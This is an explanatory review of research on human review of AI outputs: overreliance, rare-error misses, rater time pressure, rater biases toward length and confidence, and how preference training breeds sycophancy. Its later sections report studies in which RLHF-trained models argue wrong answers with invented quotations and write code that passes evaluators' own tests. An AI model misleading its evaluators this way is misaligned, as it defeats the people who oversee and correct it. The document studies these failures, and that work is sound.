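Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues tested a model of this kind in five studies with 731 people (*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, 2022). Participants picked which of four exits led out of a maze, with help from a simulated AI that was right 80% of the time. Some saw only the AI's answer, while others also saw its proposed path highlighted on the maze. Whenever the answer was wrong, the path ran through a wall, so tracing it was a diagnostic check. The researchers measured how often people accepted the AI's wrong answers.

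People who saw only the answer accepted more wrong answers on medium mazes than on small ones. Highlighting the path made no difference on small mazes, which people could solve quickly anyway, but it reduced false acceptances on the largest mazes (50 by 50 squares). The researchers had expected a reduction on medium mazes too, but did not find a clear one. When they replaced the highlighting with written directions ("left, up, right"), which take more effort to follow, people accepted more wrong answers. One version turned the path blue after it crossed a wall, and nobody who saw it accepted a wrong answer, though only 15 people did. People also accepted fewer wrong answers when each correct maze earned them 50 cents instead of one cent.

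These results count against the view that people inevitably defer to machines. They don't show that people consciously calculate whether checking is worthwhile, and Vasconcelos and colleagues describe the weighing as subconscious. Mazes also suit the model unusually well, because a path that crosses a wall is immediately recognizable as wrong, while an explanation of a wrong diagnosis may contain no visible error. The AI was also wrong one time in five, so participants who checked were soon rewarded by finding an error.

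### When errors are rare

According to the model, halving the error rate halves the benefit of checking, so reviewers should check less as systems improve. Experiments on visual search suggest that when reviewers do check, they also miss a larger share of errors as errors become rarer. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked people to find tools in cluttered images that resembled X-rays of luggage. People missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*.

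People miss extremely rare objects even more often. Mitroff and Biggs (2013) analysed data from a phone game in which players screen luggage. According to the Association for Psychological Science's summary, *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time.

When objects become rarer, people can miss a larger share of them but fewer in total. At the rates Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner found, people would miss 35 objects in 1,000 images containing 500, and 3 objects in 1,000 images containing 10. Making an AI system more accurate can therefore reduce the number of errors that get through. But an organisation that measured its reviewers while errors were common will overestimate how many of the remaining errors they catch.

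Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, list three mechanisms that may contribute to this effect. When targets are rare, people may stop searching sooner, demand stronger evidence before reporting one, or direct less attention to its features. Demanding stronger evidence is partly sensible, because the best threshold for reporting a target rises as targets become rarer. But in cancer screening, a missed tumour is much worse than an unnecessary second look, so the best threshold is lower than rarity alone would suggest.

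Trained people show the effect too. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* (Wolfe, 2016) describes a study in which radiologists read 100 mammograms, half of them with cancer, in a laboratory session. Over many months, the researchers also slipped the same cases into the hospital's normal workflow, where cancer is rare. There the radiologists missed 30% of the cancers, more than double the laboratory rate. Wolfe reports similar effects among specialists reading cervical screening tests and among newly trained airport screeners. *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect* (Hopkin) explains that in the airport study, banned objects were scarce in four sets of bags and plentiful in one, and the screeners spotted more of them in the plentiful set.

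The effect doesn't always appear. *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading* found none in a task with medical images, even among novices, and in simple laboratory searches some misses are hasty key presses that people correct if they get the chance. Where the effect does appear, it is hard to remove. Becker and colleagues list remedies that failed, including making people wait before they answer and showing them which parts of the image they haven't looked at yet. Rewards do somewhat better, and planted targets also help. In *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*, people found rare targets faster and more accurately when the rewards for different targets were unequal than when they were equal, though rarity still had a stronger effect than reward.

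These percentages can't be assumed to hold for the review of text or code, where errors have no known shape to look for. But reviewers there have the same incentive to stop early, and organisations often add to it by filtering outputs first. At VG, Norway's largest newspaper, a second AI model checks suggested headlines and other details before a journalist sees them. Trattner writes that this second model rejected about one in six of the first model's attempts in October 2026, across the newsrooms that use the system. If the filter works, journalists see fewer errors and have less reason to look for them.

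### Volume and fatigue

Checking can also take more effort as the working day goes on. The CHI 2026 map's *When Help Hurts* summarizes an experiment by Fan, Liu, Pan and Zhang in which 60 people did three programming tasks with and without AI assistance. The researchers used the same language model throughout and changed only how people worked with it, such as through a chat window or suggestions inside the code. They measured *verification load* from signs of checking and repair, including failed runs, rewritten code, pauses and switches between windows. AI help reduced the overall workload and made people faster and more accurate. Yet stress and fatigue rose from task to task, and verification load statistically accounted for part of the rise. Most of the evidence comes from a single session, so it cannot show the effects of months of such work.

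Self-reports from longer use suggest the same thing. In *Defining AI Fatigue in Academic Contexts* (2026), 310 participants described mental strain from processing AI outputs and checking them repeatedly. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, discuss "approval fatigue," in which an agent keeps asking for permission to continue and its user, after many harmless requests, stops paying close attention to them. They add that extended use of automation erodes the skills a supervisor needs. If they are right, c rises and Δd falls, and both changes make the diagnostic check less worthwhile.

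Reviewer-hours limit how much an organisation can review. *Flow-by-Flow* expresses this limit as V × L ≤ C, where V is the number of outputs, L here means the time needed to review one properly, and C is the reviewer time available. Four reviewers who each have 30 hours a week can spend ten minutes on each of 720 outputs. If 1,440 arrive, they must either leave half unreviewed or spend five minutes on each. Reviewers then approve many outputs with little examination.

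Hiring more reviewers delays overload only briefly when the load grows fast. If the load grows by 30% a year, doubling the staff delays overload by ln 2 / ln 1.3, or about 2.6 years. Slowing the growth helps more, so *Flow-by-Flow* proposes limits on what submitters may send. The argument is theoretical, and nobody has calibrated it. It applies mainly where anyone can submit work, as with patents, court filings and academic papers, and not to hospital staff who read scans for a fixed population.

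Patent offices provide some evidence that time pressure makes reviewers lenient. *Flow-by-Flow* cites research on examiners who had fewer hours for each application after they were promoted. They then searched less for earlier inventions and granted more patents, and those patents were less often valid. Searching for earlier inventions is the diagnostic check in this job, and it takes time. The pressure may be growing. The Japan Patent Office received 82,188 applications in December 2025, about 2.7 times as many as the month before, and the trade press linked the surge to drafting with AI.

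### Time limits, pay and quotas

Some employers set a time limit for each judgement. In September 2025, The Guardian reported on raters who assess the answers of Google's AI products for a contractor, GlobalLogic. One said that her limit had fallen from 30 minutes a task to 15, in which she had to read, fact-check and rate responses of about 500 words or more. Another described doing dozens of tasks a day, with ten minutes for each. Reading two responses of that length takes about four minutes. If each contains ten factual claims, that leaves about half a minute to check each claim in a 15-minute task, and 18 seconds in a ten-minute one. In that time, a rater can notice that a claim sounds odd but can seldom find and read a source. Google replied that the ratings are one of many data points it uses to measure its systems and do not directly affect its models.

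Some crowd workers have saved time by passing the task to a language model. Veselovsky, Ribeiro and West (2023), in *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, asked 44 workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk to summarise medical abstracts, and estimated from keystrokes and a text classifier that 33–46% had used a model. In a later study, Veselovsky and colleagues estimated a share of about 30%, which fell by about half when they asked workers not to use a model and made using one harder, for instance by disabling copy and paste. These workers were writing summaries, so the figures are weak evidence of how many raters do the same. But a rater who did would be submitting a model's preferences as human judgement.

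In April 2024, +972 Magazine, an Israeli-Palestinian outlet, published accounts by six Israeli intelligence officers of Lavender, a system that they said had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians in Gaza as suspected militants. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each person before authorising a strike. According to the magazine's sources, the main check was whether the person was a man, since the armed groups had no women in their ranks. Hearing a woman's voice on an intercepted call would expose an error, but the check could not distinguish a male civilian from a male fighter. The sources said the army knew that the system was wrong about 10% of the time, yet they were not required to examine the underlying intelligence. The Israeli military denied the account, saying that it does not use an AI system to identify militants and that its information systems are only tools for analysts,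 who must independently verify that each target is lawful.

Pay can have the same effect as a time limit. Suppose a rater earns $1 per answer. She makes $20 an hour if she spends three minutes judging how well each answer reads, but only about $4.60 if she also spends ten minutes checking the facts. A quota has the same effect on a salaried reviewer, because each careful check means a missed target or unpaid overtime. Some insurers' doctors have approved denials in bulk under similar pressure. Every approval, right or wrong, adds to the count of finished reviews, while a false acceptance may appear months later in someone else's figures.

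Quality controls can reinforce the reliance on surface checks. If a manager scores reviewers by how often they agree with one another, and most of them judge by fluency, a reviewer who finds a hidden error will disagree with the others. Checking the claim itself then takes her more time and lowers her score.

Some employers also reward staff for producing more AI output, which leaves more to review. According to a Harvard Business Review article quoted in beSpacific's *When Using AI Leads to "Brain Fry"* (2026), some firms use the amount of text their employees' AI tools process as one measure of performance, and Meta counts the lines of code that AI generates for its engineers. Engineers measured this way benefit from accepting code rather than spending time questioning it. Pressure can also build without formal targets. Scientific American's *AI was supposed to save coders time* describes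 a study of one US technology company where employees took on more tasks and worked faster and for longer after adopting AI, although the company had not required them to use it.

### Laws that require a reviewer

Many laws and policies address the risks of automated decisions by requiring human oversight. Ben Green (2022) surveyed 41 such policies in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*. He argues that people mostly lack the ability these policies depend on, since research suggests that reviewers often fail to tell an algorithm's good advice from its bad. Requiring oversight can then do harm by making a faulty system look safe to adopt and shifting the blame for its mistakes onto the reviewer. Green wants agencies to justify using an algorithm at all and to show evidence, before deploying it, that the planned oversight works.

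Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that overseers can understand the systems' limits, interpret their outputs, and override or stop them. A separate article requires the organisations that use these systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. But neither article specifies what evidence a reviewer must examine, how much time she must have, or what share of wrong outputs she should catch. For systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric data, Article 14 generally requires two people to verify each match separately before anyone acts on it, but it does not specify what they should compare. Mitchell and colleagues complain more broadly that governance frameworks list what overseers must be able to do but include little about whether they realistically can at each decision.

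The article's wording is general because it covers both software that sorts job applications and software inside medical devices, and no single checklist would suit both. Technical standards and regulators' guidance could fill in the detail for each use. A regulator could also leave the method open and require a result, such as a minimum detection rate on outputs with known errors, which is close to what Green proposes.

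These duties were due to take effect from August 2026, but an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus postponed them, as The National Law Review reported in July 2026. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to high-risk uses that the Act lists, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products already covered by EU safety law.

Courts can change the reviewer's incentives without prescribing a check, by penalizing false acceptances. Blanchard and colleagues point to judges in several jurisdictions who have sanctioned lawyers for filing AI-written documents with invented citations, treating these as failures of professional verification. For a lawyer, a sanction raises L far above an hour of rework, and looking up a case takes only minutes. The threat works best where someone else is likely to find the error, such as an opposing lawyer who looks up the same citation. A rater who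 scores a false answer highly seldom has an opponent who will check it.

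## What raters of AI answers respond to when asked about quality or accuracy

Raters tend to favour answers that sound confident, run long, use lists and cite sources. Scores don't show what raters looked at, so researchers have inferred this both by changing one property of the answers to see whether the scores move and by looking for properties that high-scoring answers share.

Preferring a longer answer isn't always a mistake. Someone who asks how to bleed a radiator may want the extra length and numbered steps. To show that raters are substituting a proxy, researchers have to ask them about a property that length or tone can't give an answer, such as truth, and compare their verdicts with a more careful check. In most studies, researchers have instead asked which answer is better, or how far people trust it.

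### Confident wording

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, asked raters about errors directly. They had five language models write news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, with hidden instructions to write assertively, hesitantly, or in simple or complex language. Crowd workers then marked which answers contained each of several kinds of error, with instructions to look facts up on Wikipedia or Google when judging factual errors. To estimate the true error rates, the researchers carefully checked 300 answers themselves.

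| Instruction to the model | Answers the crowd workers marked as factually wrong | Answers the researchers marked as factually wrong |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Answer hesitantly | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Answer assertively | 2.2% | 24.6% |
| Use simple language | 5.1% | 25.0% |
| Use complex language | 4.4% | 18.6% |

Even if every answer the crowd workers marked really was wrong, they caught only about a fifth of the wrong answers written without a special instruction and about one in eleven of the wrong assertive answers.

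With the hesitant instruction, the researchers found fewer errors than in ordinary answers, but the crowd workers marked more. The crowd workers apparently took an uncertain tone as a sign of error. Hosking and colleagues noticed that hesitant answers tended to be shorter and so contained fewer factual claims that could be wrong. For example, when asked how to make sloe gin, one model normally gave a full recipe, which wrongly described sloes as prune plums. With the hesitant instruction, it gave a disclaimer and a brief outline of how to make ordinary gin.

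These figures are rough. If the researchers divided their 300 answers evenly among the five instructions, each percentage is based on about 60 answers, and the drop from 20.3% to 12.5% is a difference of about five answers. The researchers also designed the experiment, and they don't consider their own verdicts strictly unbiased. But neither problem easily explains the gap of 22 percentage points between the two groups on assertive answers.

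The crowd workers marked fewer errors than the researchers even when they had the information they needed. They were also asked to mark answers that misrepresented the prompt, such as a summary that changed what an article said, and they had the prompt in front of them. They marked 2.6% of assertive answers and 8.5% of hesitant ones for this, while the researchers marked 19.3% and 14.6%. A lack of information therefore can't explain all of the gap. A taste for confident prose can't explain the gap, because the workers were asked whether the facts were right. Haste probably contributed. A typical worker spent less than three minutes on each pair of answers, based on a fee of 60 pence per pair and median pay above £13 an hour. Some workers may also have known that they were judging by tone.

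Raters' overall impression of an answer can also affect how they judge its particular properties, which psychologists call a halo effect. In an earlier round, Hosking and colleagues sometimes showed crowd workers an answer that belonged to a different prompt. The workers rightly marked these answers as irrelevant. They also marked them as factually wrong more often, although the instructions told them to judge the facts regardless of the request.

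In that round, another group scored the answers from 1 to 5 by whatever criteria they thought important. Refusing to answer lowered the score most, and factual errors lowered it much less. Raters may care more about truth than this suggests, because the researchers had to rely on crowd workers to mark which answers were wrong, and any correct answers marked as wrong would make the estimated penalty for real errors too small. Overall scores followed the marked errors more closely when the people giving the scores had first checked the answers for errors themselves.

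### Length and layout

Most evidence on length comes from votes on which of two answers is better. *RSI Arena* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared chat models that ten AI agents had trained. Visitors typed a question, saw answers from two unnamed models and voted for the better one. The longer answer won 72% of the 999 votes that picked a winner. It won 57% of the time when it was less than 1.2 times as long as the other answer, and 81% when it was more than 6.7 times as long. Huang and colleagues discarded votes from people who hadn't had time to read both answers, and voters passed 100 of 102 attention checks in which one answer was off-topic, so carelessness doesn't explain much of the preference for longer answers.

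Many of the short answers may have been inadequate. The lowest-rated model's median answer was 473 characters long, and a fifth of its answers were under 150. About a third of the questions asked for analysis or explanation, which seldom fits into a sentence or two.

Other studies found almost no difference in average length between preferred and rejected answers. *Peering Through Preferences* (Bansal, Dang and Grover, 2023) found this with answers from one small model, whose low length limit meant that no answer could run to several paragraphs. Bansal and colleagues also told their raters to consider accuracy, coherence and harmlessness, which gave them a reason to look beyond presentation. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) reports averages of 956 characters for preferred answers and 940 for rejected ones in another data set. Similar averages don't rule out a preference for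 length, since a few very long rejected answers can offset many pairs in which the preferred answer was slightly longer. But these results are consistent with the 57% that Huang and colleagues found for answers of similar length.

Raters' verdicts can also depend on whether they score answers one at a time or choose between two. Bansal and colleagues used both methods, and the results differed for 58% of the pairs. The researchers suggest that raters gave denser answers higher scores, but paid more attention to accuracy when they compared two answers directly.

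### What style control removes

Websites that rank models by public votes try to correct for presentation with a method called *style control*. They start from the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each AI model a rating and predicts the outcome of a vote from the difference between two ratings. Style control adds the measured differences between the two answers:

Pr(A beats B) = σ(ln 10 × (r_A − r_B) + γ · z).

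Here r_A and r_B are the ratings, on a scale where a difference of 1 means tenfold odds of winning. The list z contains the differences in features such as length, list items, headers and bold text, and γ contains their weights. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x) turns the sum into a probability. Huang and colleagues calculate each difference as (f_A − f_B)/(f_A + f_B), so a 300-word answer against a 100-word one gets 0.5, and then rescale it by how much such differences usually vary. They estimate the ratings and weights together from all the votes. *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (2024) states the aim as a question: "What would the preference be if everyone has the same style?"

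The method works because the same model's answers vary in style. Suppose model A beats model B 70% of the time when A's answer is longer, 30% when it is shorter, and 50% when the two are equally long. The models are the same in all three cases, so the regression attributes the differences to length and gives A and B equal ratings. If A's answers were always longer by the same proportion, it would be impossible to tell from the votes whether people liked A or liked length.

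In the first round of voting in Huang and colleagues' study, a one-standard-deviation advantage in list items multiplied an answer's odds of winning by about 1.34, turning an even contest into a 57% chance. The same advantage in length multiplied the odds by only 1.18, for a 54% chance, and the data were also compatible with no effect. Length had looked far more important in the raw votes, presumably because longer answers also had more lists and came more often from models that people liked for other reasons. These effects can evidently change a good deal between two similar votes. In a second round, after the agents had trained their models further, the multiplier for length rose to 1.48, while bold text, which had helped in the first round, no longer did.

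Controlling for style can change which model ranks first. On the scale public leaderboards use, a 100-point lead corresponds to a 64% chance of winning. Before style control, an NVIDIA chat model led the best agent-trained model by 1,182 to 1,161. Afterwards they were almost level, at 1,094 and 1,095. The lowest-rated model, which often gave very short answers, gained 91 points but stayed last.

However, style control can't separate raters' preference for length from their preference for what the extra words contain. If a good answer needs a paragraph of warnings, the regression may attribute part of their value to length and subtract it. The method can also remove too little, because it corrects only for measured features. Those usually don't include tone, which misled the crowd workers in Hosking and colleagues' study. Across the ten agent-trained models, the correlation between median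 answer length and rating fell only from 0.78 to 0.72 after the correction. Either the correction was incomplete or the models that wrote more were also better.

Researchers who collect such votes are cautious about them. *compar:IA* (2026), on the French government's site for comparing chatbots, describes the effect of style as "difficult to disentangle from genuine user preference" and adds that some users may not read both answers before they vote. *What Wins a Vote?* (2026), an analysis of votes from that site, warns that a style-controlled rating "should not be read as pure skill". Such a rating also still measures preference, so if people like a false answer for its clear explanation, correcting for length or bold text will not reveal that it is false.

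A more direct test is to change which answer is longer. For *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had 51 practising lawyers judge AI-written legal work, such as contract clauses and analyses of court filings. The researchers had instructed one model to write at three levels of quality. When the lawyers compared two pieces, they chose the one from the higher level 67% of the time, but higher-level pieces also tended to be longer. For 300 comparisons, the researchers therefore generated a new version of the lower-level piece to reverse which piece was longer, and had lawyers judge the pairs again. The researchers estimate that about 66% of the higher-level pieces' advantage over chance was associated with length.

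This estimate assumes that being longer helps the better piece as much as being shorter hurts it. If the better piece wins 65% of the time when it is longer, 15 points above chance, length accounts for about 10 of those points and everything else for 5. When the better piece is shorter, everything else still adds 5 points but length subtracts about 10, so the piece wins only about 45% of the time.

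Even this result doesn't prove that the lawyers were biased. Good legal work often covers exceptions and competing interpretations, which takes space, and the new versions may have covered more of them. But the lawyers spent a median of only 1.9 minutes on each comparison, whereas they took 4.7 minutes to score a single piece against a detailed list of criteria. Yang and colleagues suggest that shortcuts such as favouring the longer piece may explain part of the difference.

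### Citations

Preferring answers with citations is harder to justify when the cited pages are unrelated to the answer. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) had 303 people ask a chatbot ten questions of their own and rate their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. Some participants saw answers without citations, and others saw answers with one or five. The researchers added the citations after the chatbot had written the answer, so the citations couldn't make it more accurate. Some participants got links from a web search for the answer's content, while others got random links that belonged to earlier participants' questions.

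Average trust was 7.73 without citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five. The difference between one and five could easily be chance. After adjusting for age, education and other characteristics, Ding and colleagues estimated that citations added 0.39 points of trust and that random links removed 0.27 of those points. That puts answers with random links about 0.13 points above answers with no links. This is weak evidence for their conclusion that even random citations raised trust, because each of the two estimates has a standard error of about 0.09 and the analysis treated ten ratings from one person as if they came from ten people. The stronger finding is that links to unrelated pages did so little to lower trust in an answer.

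One reason is that participants rarely checked where the links led. They could see a link's address by hovering over its number, but did so for only 193 of the 1,976 answers with citations, just under 10%. People can't tell from an address whether a page supports a claim, but they can often tell that it's about something else. When participants had looked at random links, their average trust was 7.55, about the same as for answers with no citations. Across all answers with citations, people who looked also reported less trust than those who didn't. They may have lost trust because of what they saw, or looked because they already had doubts.

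Ding and colleagues asked about trust, which is close to accuracy but not the same. A reader may reasonably trust an answer more because she could check its sources later. A random link doesn't let her do that, so this can't explain any trust that random links add.

Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Search Arena*, found a similar pattern in more than 12,000 votes on chatbots that search the web. Answers with more citations tended to win. In about 800 conversations, they used an AI model to judge whether each cited page supported the claim it was cited for, then added the counts of supporting, irrelevant and contradicting citations to a Bradley–Terry regression. The weight was 0.29 for supporting citations and 0.27 for irrelevant ones, while contradicting citations had no clear effect. Voters seem to have rewarded irrelevant citations about as much as supporting ones.

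Some of the irrelevant citations linked to pages on related subjects or were attached to claims that differed subtly from the source, so a voter would have had to open the page and read it to spot the problem. Mistakes by the AI model that sorted the citations would also make the two weights look more alike than they are. The votes recorded which answer people preferred, so some voters may have liked the extra reading even where it didn't support the claim.

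The same votes are some evidence that people want length when it is useful. The weight on length was 0.33 overall but only 0.16 for questions that asked for a particular fact. If voters had favoured long answers automatically, the two weights should have been closer.

### Agreement with the user

Raters may also prefer answers that agree with them, according to research by Sharma and colleagues cited in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026). Hosking and colleagues cite the same research to say that training a model on people's preferences can, as a result, make it less truthful and more sycophantic, meaning it tells users what they want to hear.

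Agreement with the rater's own opinion is a tempting proxy because it often works. Suppose a rater sees one right and one wrong answer to each of 100 questions and always picks the one that matches her opinion. If she is right about 90 of the questions, she picks the right answer 90 times and looks like a good judge. But she rejects the right answer on the other ten, where she most needed the AI's help. On voting sites, the person voting usually also asked the question, so a false belief can affect both the question's wording and the vote. Asking the rater to judge accuracy instead of quality wouldn't necessarily help, because the wrong answer looks accurate to her.

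Ding and colleagues' results hint indirectly that people may trust answers more when they agree with them. Participants rated their trust in answers to political questions about 0.3 points higher than their trust in other answers. After reading the questions and answers, the researchers suggested that people often word political questions to fit what they already think, and so get answers they like. This explanation is a guess, because the researchers didn't measure whether the answers matched each person's opinions.

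### What people say they value

People who reward long answers don't usually say that length matters most to them. Chen and colleagues analysed PRISM, a public data set from late 2023 in which 1,396 people first rated the importance of various properties of AI answers. On average, they rated helpfulness highest, at 90 out of 100, and being "factual and informative" second, at 89. They then held several conversations with AI models. Up to four models answered each opening message, and the participants scored each answer from 1 to 100.

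When Chen and colleagues compared answers to the same message, length was more strongly associated with the score than any other feature they measured. Answers that were one standard deviation longer scored 5.6 points higher, after the researchers adjusted for other features and for which model had written the answer. The corresponding figures were 3.7 points for relevance to the message, 1.9 for lists and headings, and −2.1 for refusals and disclaimers. Cautious wording made almost no difference, although participants had rated the importance of safety at 80 on average. Later in the conversations, people scored pairs of answers from a single model, and the figure for length was only 1.8 points.

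The mismatch between what people say and what they reward is partly a measurement problem. Chen and colleagues looked for a text feature to represent each property in the survey. For "factual and informative", they counted numbers and capitalised words, which can't distinguish a true date from a false one. People who gave a property more importance did not, on average, reward the matching text feature significantly more. They did give higher scores to models that other participants had perceived as strong on that property. Their stated priorities therefore helped predict which models they would score highly, but were little help in predicting how they would reward features such as length.

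After each conversation, participants also rated how strongly their chosen answer showed each property and how much each property had influenced their choice. The two ratings were closely related, and people who found an answer factual tended to say, probably sincerely, that they had chosen it for that reason. But of the twelve text features, length best predicted how factual and informative people found the answer, although the association was weak. A rater can therefore report that she judged accuracy when her impression of it came partly from length.

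At least 24% of participants asked for more length or detail at some point in their written comments, and at least 7% asked for less. Those who asked for shorter answers also rewarded length less in their other conversations. The median answer had only 57 words, so a longer one could easily have told the reader something useful. The survey item combined "factual" with "informative", and nobody checked whether the answers were true. The data therefore can't show how often people mistook length for accuracy and how often they correctly noticed that a longer answer was more informative.

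## What training on proxy-driven ratings does to a model

Training on ratings makes a model produce more of whatever its raters reward, including proxies such as confident wording. The effect on accuracy depends on how much weight raters give it and how it relates to the proxy.

Suppose raters score each answer by

R = wT + (1 − w)H,

where T is the target attribute, such as accuracy, H is the proxy, such as confident wording, and w is the weight that raters give the target. T and H both follow the standard normal distribution, a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. An answer with T = 1 is therefore more accurate than about 84% of the model's answers.

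A developer generates 16 answers to a question and keeps the one with the highest rating. The highest of 16 independent draws from a normal distribution lies on average about 1.77 standard deviations above the mean, so R rises by that much. T rises by 1.77 times its correlation with R, which is

corr(T, R) = (w + (1 − w)ρ) / √(w² + (1 − w)² + 2w(1 − w)ρ),

where ρ is the correlation between T and H.

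| Weight on the target (w) | Correlation of T and H (ρ) | Correlation of T and R | Change in T | Change in H |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.71 | +1.25 | +1.25 |
| 0.2 | 0 | 0.24 | +0.43 | +1.71 |
| 0.2 | −0.5 | −0.28 | −0.49 | +1.71 |

Raters who give accuracy only a fifth of the weight still improve accuracy a little if the proxy is unrelated to it. If confident answers tend to be less accurate, as in the last row, the same raters make accuracy worse. The answers they select have an average T of −0.49, which is lower than about 69% of the model's answers. With w = 0.2, accuracy falls whenever ρ is below −0.25. Such a correlation is plausible for confident wording, since Hosking and colleagues found more errors in assertive answers than in hesitant ones. Ratings rise by 1.77 standard deviations in all three cases, so a developer who tracks only ratings can't tell the cases apart.

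The calculation assumes that T and H are jointly normal, that raters weigh them the same way in every answer, and that ratings contain no random error. Random error would make the changes in T smaller but would not change their direction. The calculation also leaves out the reward model's mistakes.

Real answers also don't follow a bell curve, but Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, prove a more general version that holds for any distribution. Picking the highest-scoring of N answers makes a trait more common exactly when the trait is positively correlated with U^(N−1), where U is the share of the model's answers that score no higher than the one in question. As N grows, only the highest-scoring answers count. Increasing N can therefore turn a decrease in a trait into an increase, for instance if sycophantic answers score badly on average but a few score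 extremely well.

### What repeated training adds

Unlike picking the best of 16 answers, training changes the model, making the selected kind of answer more typical. The next round then selects from the new answers. If each round moved the average answer to the average of the previously selected ones and left the spread and correlations unchanged, five rounds of the last case in the table would lower accuracy by about 2.5 standard deviations.

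Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, describe each step with an equation from evolutionary biology, the Price equation. For a trait of the answers themselves, it says that

change in the average trait = Cov(ω, s),

where s is how much of the trait an answer has and ω is the factor by which the training step multiplies that answer's probability. Suppose half of a model's answers agree with the user, and a step makes each of those 10% more likely and each of the others 10% less likely. The covariance is 0.05, and the share that agree rises from 50% to 55%. The equation accounts for a step after the fact and can't forecast a whole run, because the covariance changes as the model does. Selection also runs out of material. Shapira and colleagues show that the shift in an all-or-nothing trait is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the share of answers that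 have it, so a model that almost never endorses users' mistakes changes little.

A model can learn to follow wrong hints even when the reward is perfectly accurate. Soubki and colleagues trained a small language model on arithmetic questions with four options, rewarding only correct answers. Each prompt included a hint from "another person", which was right 10% to 90% of the time, depending on the run. When hints were right 75% or 90% of the time, two of three runs produced a model that followed almost every wrong hint in later tests. At 50%, one of three did. At 10% and 25%, and in runs without hints, wrong hints had almost no effect by the end. A model trained without hints got 99% of the questions right, so the model was capable of the arithmetic.

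The model learned to follow the hint, a proxy that usually earned the reward, even though no rater preferred agreement. Checking every training answer carefully would not have prevented this, but including more questions with wrong hints might have. The model was tiny by current standards, and results varied widely between runs at the same setting, so the experiment shows a possible mechanism but not how common it is.

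### A test with human evaluators

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen, Zhong and colleagues tested whether RLHF makes wrong answers harder for people to catch. In one task, a model picked one of two answers to a question about a long story and argued for its choice. Thirty-five evaluators hired through a freelancing site had three minutes to decide which answer was right. They had the story, but it was around 5,000 tokens (word fragments) long, which would take most people about 15 minutes to read. In the other task, a model wrote a program to solve a given problem, and ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to decide whether it was correct. They could write their own tests and run the program.

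For the story questions, the researchers trained one model on a reward model that imitated people's verdicts on such arguments, and another on a reward model built from public votes between chatbots. For programming, they rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests, because evaluators in a pilot study mostly relied on a couple of simple tests. Training barely changed how often the models were right, but people approved the models' work more often.

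| Task and training reward | Rise in approval | False acceptance, before and after | Wrong verdicts of either kind, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Story questions, verdicts on arguments | 6.0 points | 41.0%, 65.1% | 42.9%, 58.5% |
| Story questions, public votes | 9.4 points | 46.7%, 70.2% | 40.8%, 48.2% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | 14.3 points | 29.6%, 47.9% | 31.3%, 45.7% |

The false acceptance rates cover only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so they don't reflect a change in which questions it failed. After the model was trained on verdicts, evaluators choosing between two answers were wrong 58.5% of the time, more often than if they had guessed at random.

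The evaluators spent at least as much time checking the model's work after training as before. They used the full three minutes on the stories in both cases, spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds against 540), and wrote slightly more tests for them. But the model's work had changed. Before training, its arguments for wrong answers sometimes contradicted themselves or cited irrelevant evidence. Afterwards they were consistent, with more convincing invented quotations and statistics, or real passages picked to support the wrong choice. The wrong programs had fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, so evaluators relied more on their own tests, which those programs often passed. In one case the trained model's program passed only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests, compared with 58.3% for the earlier model's attempt, yet it passed every test the evaluator wrote.

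Wen and colleagues also trained models using a reward based on whether answers were actually correct. Those models became more accurate, and their wrong answers misled people far less often, which suggests that the flawed reward caused the problem rather than reinforcement learning itself.

### What a re-examination found

A later look at the code weakened these conclusions. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found that the training program had cut each story to about 480 tokens, roughly a tenth of the average length. Another AI model, which they used to compare the full and shortened stories, judged 86–88% of the questions unanswerable from what remained. The reward models were not given any of the story. When Chandna, Fluri and Carroll re-ran the training on public votes, the model gave the same letter, always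 A or always B, about 98% of the time. It could not learn to answer correctly, so it could raise its reward only by arguing better.

Chandna and colleagues then repeated that run with the full story, a newer base model, and instructions to reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and the reward and accuracy no longer moved in opposite directions. They attribute the original decline in accuracy entirely to the missing text. But when they kept the newer model and cut the stories again, accuracy stayed near chance and didn't fall, so one of their other changes must have mattered too. They also didn't show any of the new answers to people, so the model that stayed near chance might still have become more persuasive.

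Wen and colleagues replied in an online version of the critique, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF?* They said that popular training software often cuts long inputs, and that they withheld the story from the reward model to imitate raters with no time to read it. The second point is reasonable, because raters often can't check a long source. But it doesn't justify shortening the story for the model that has to answer, because a rater in a hurry may well be supervising a model that has the whole document.

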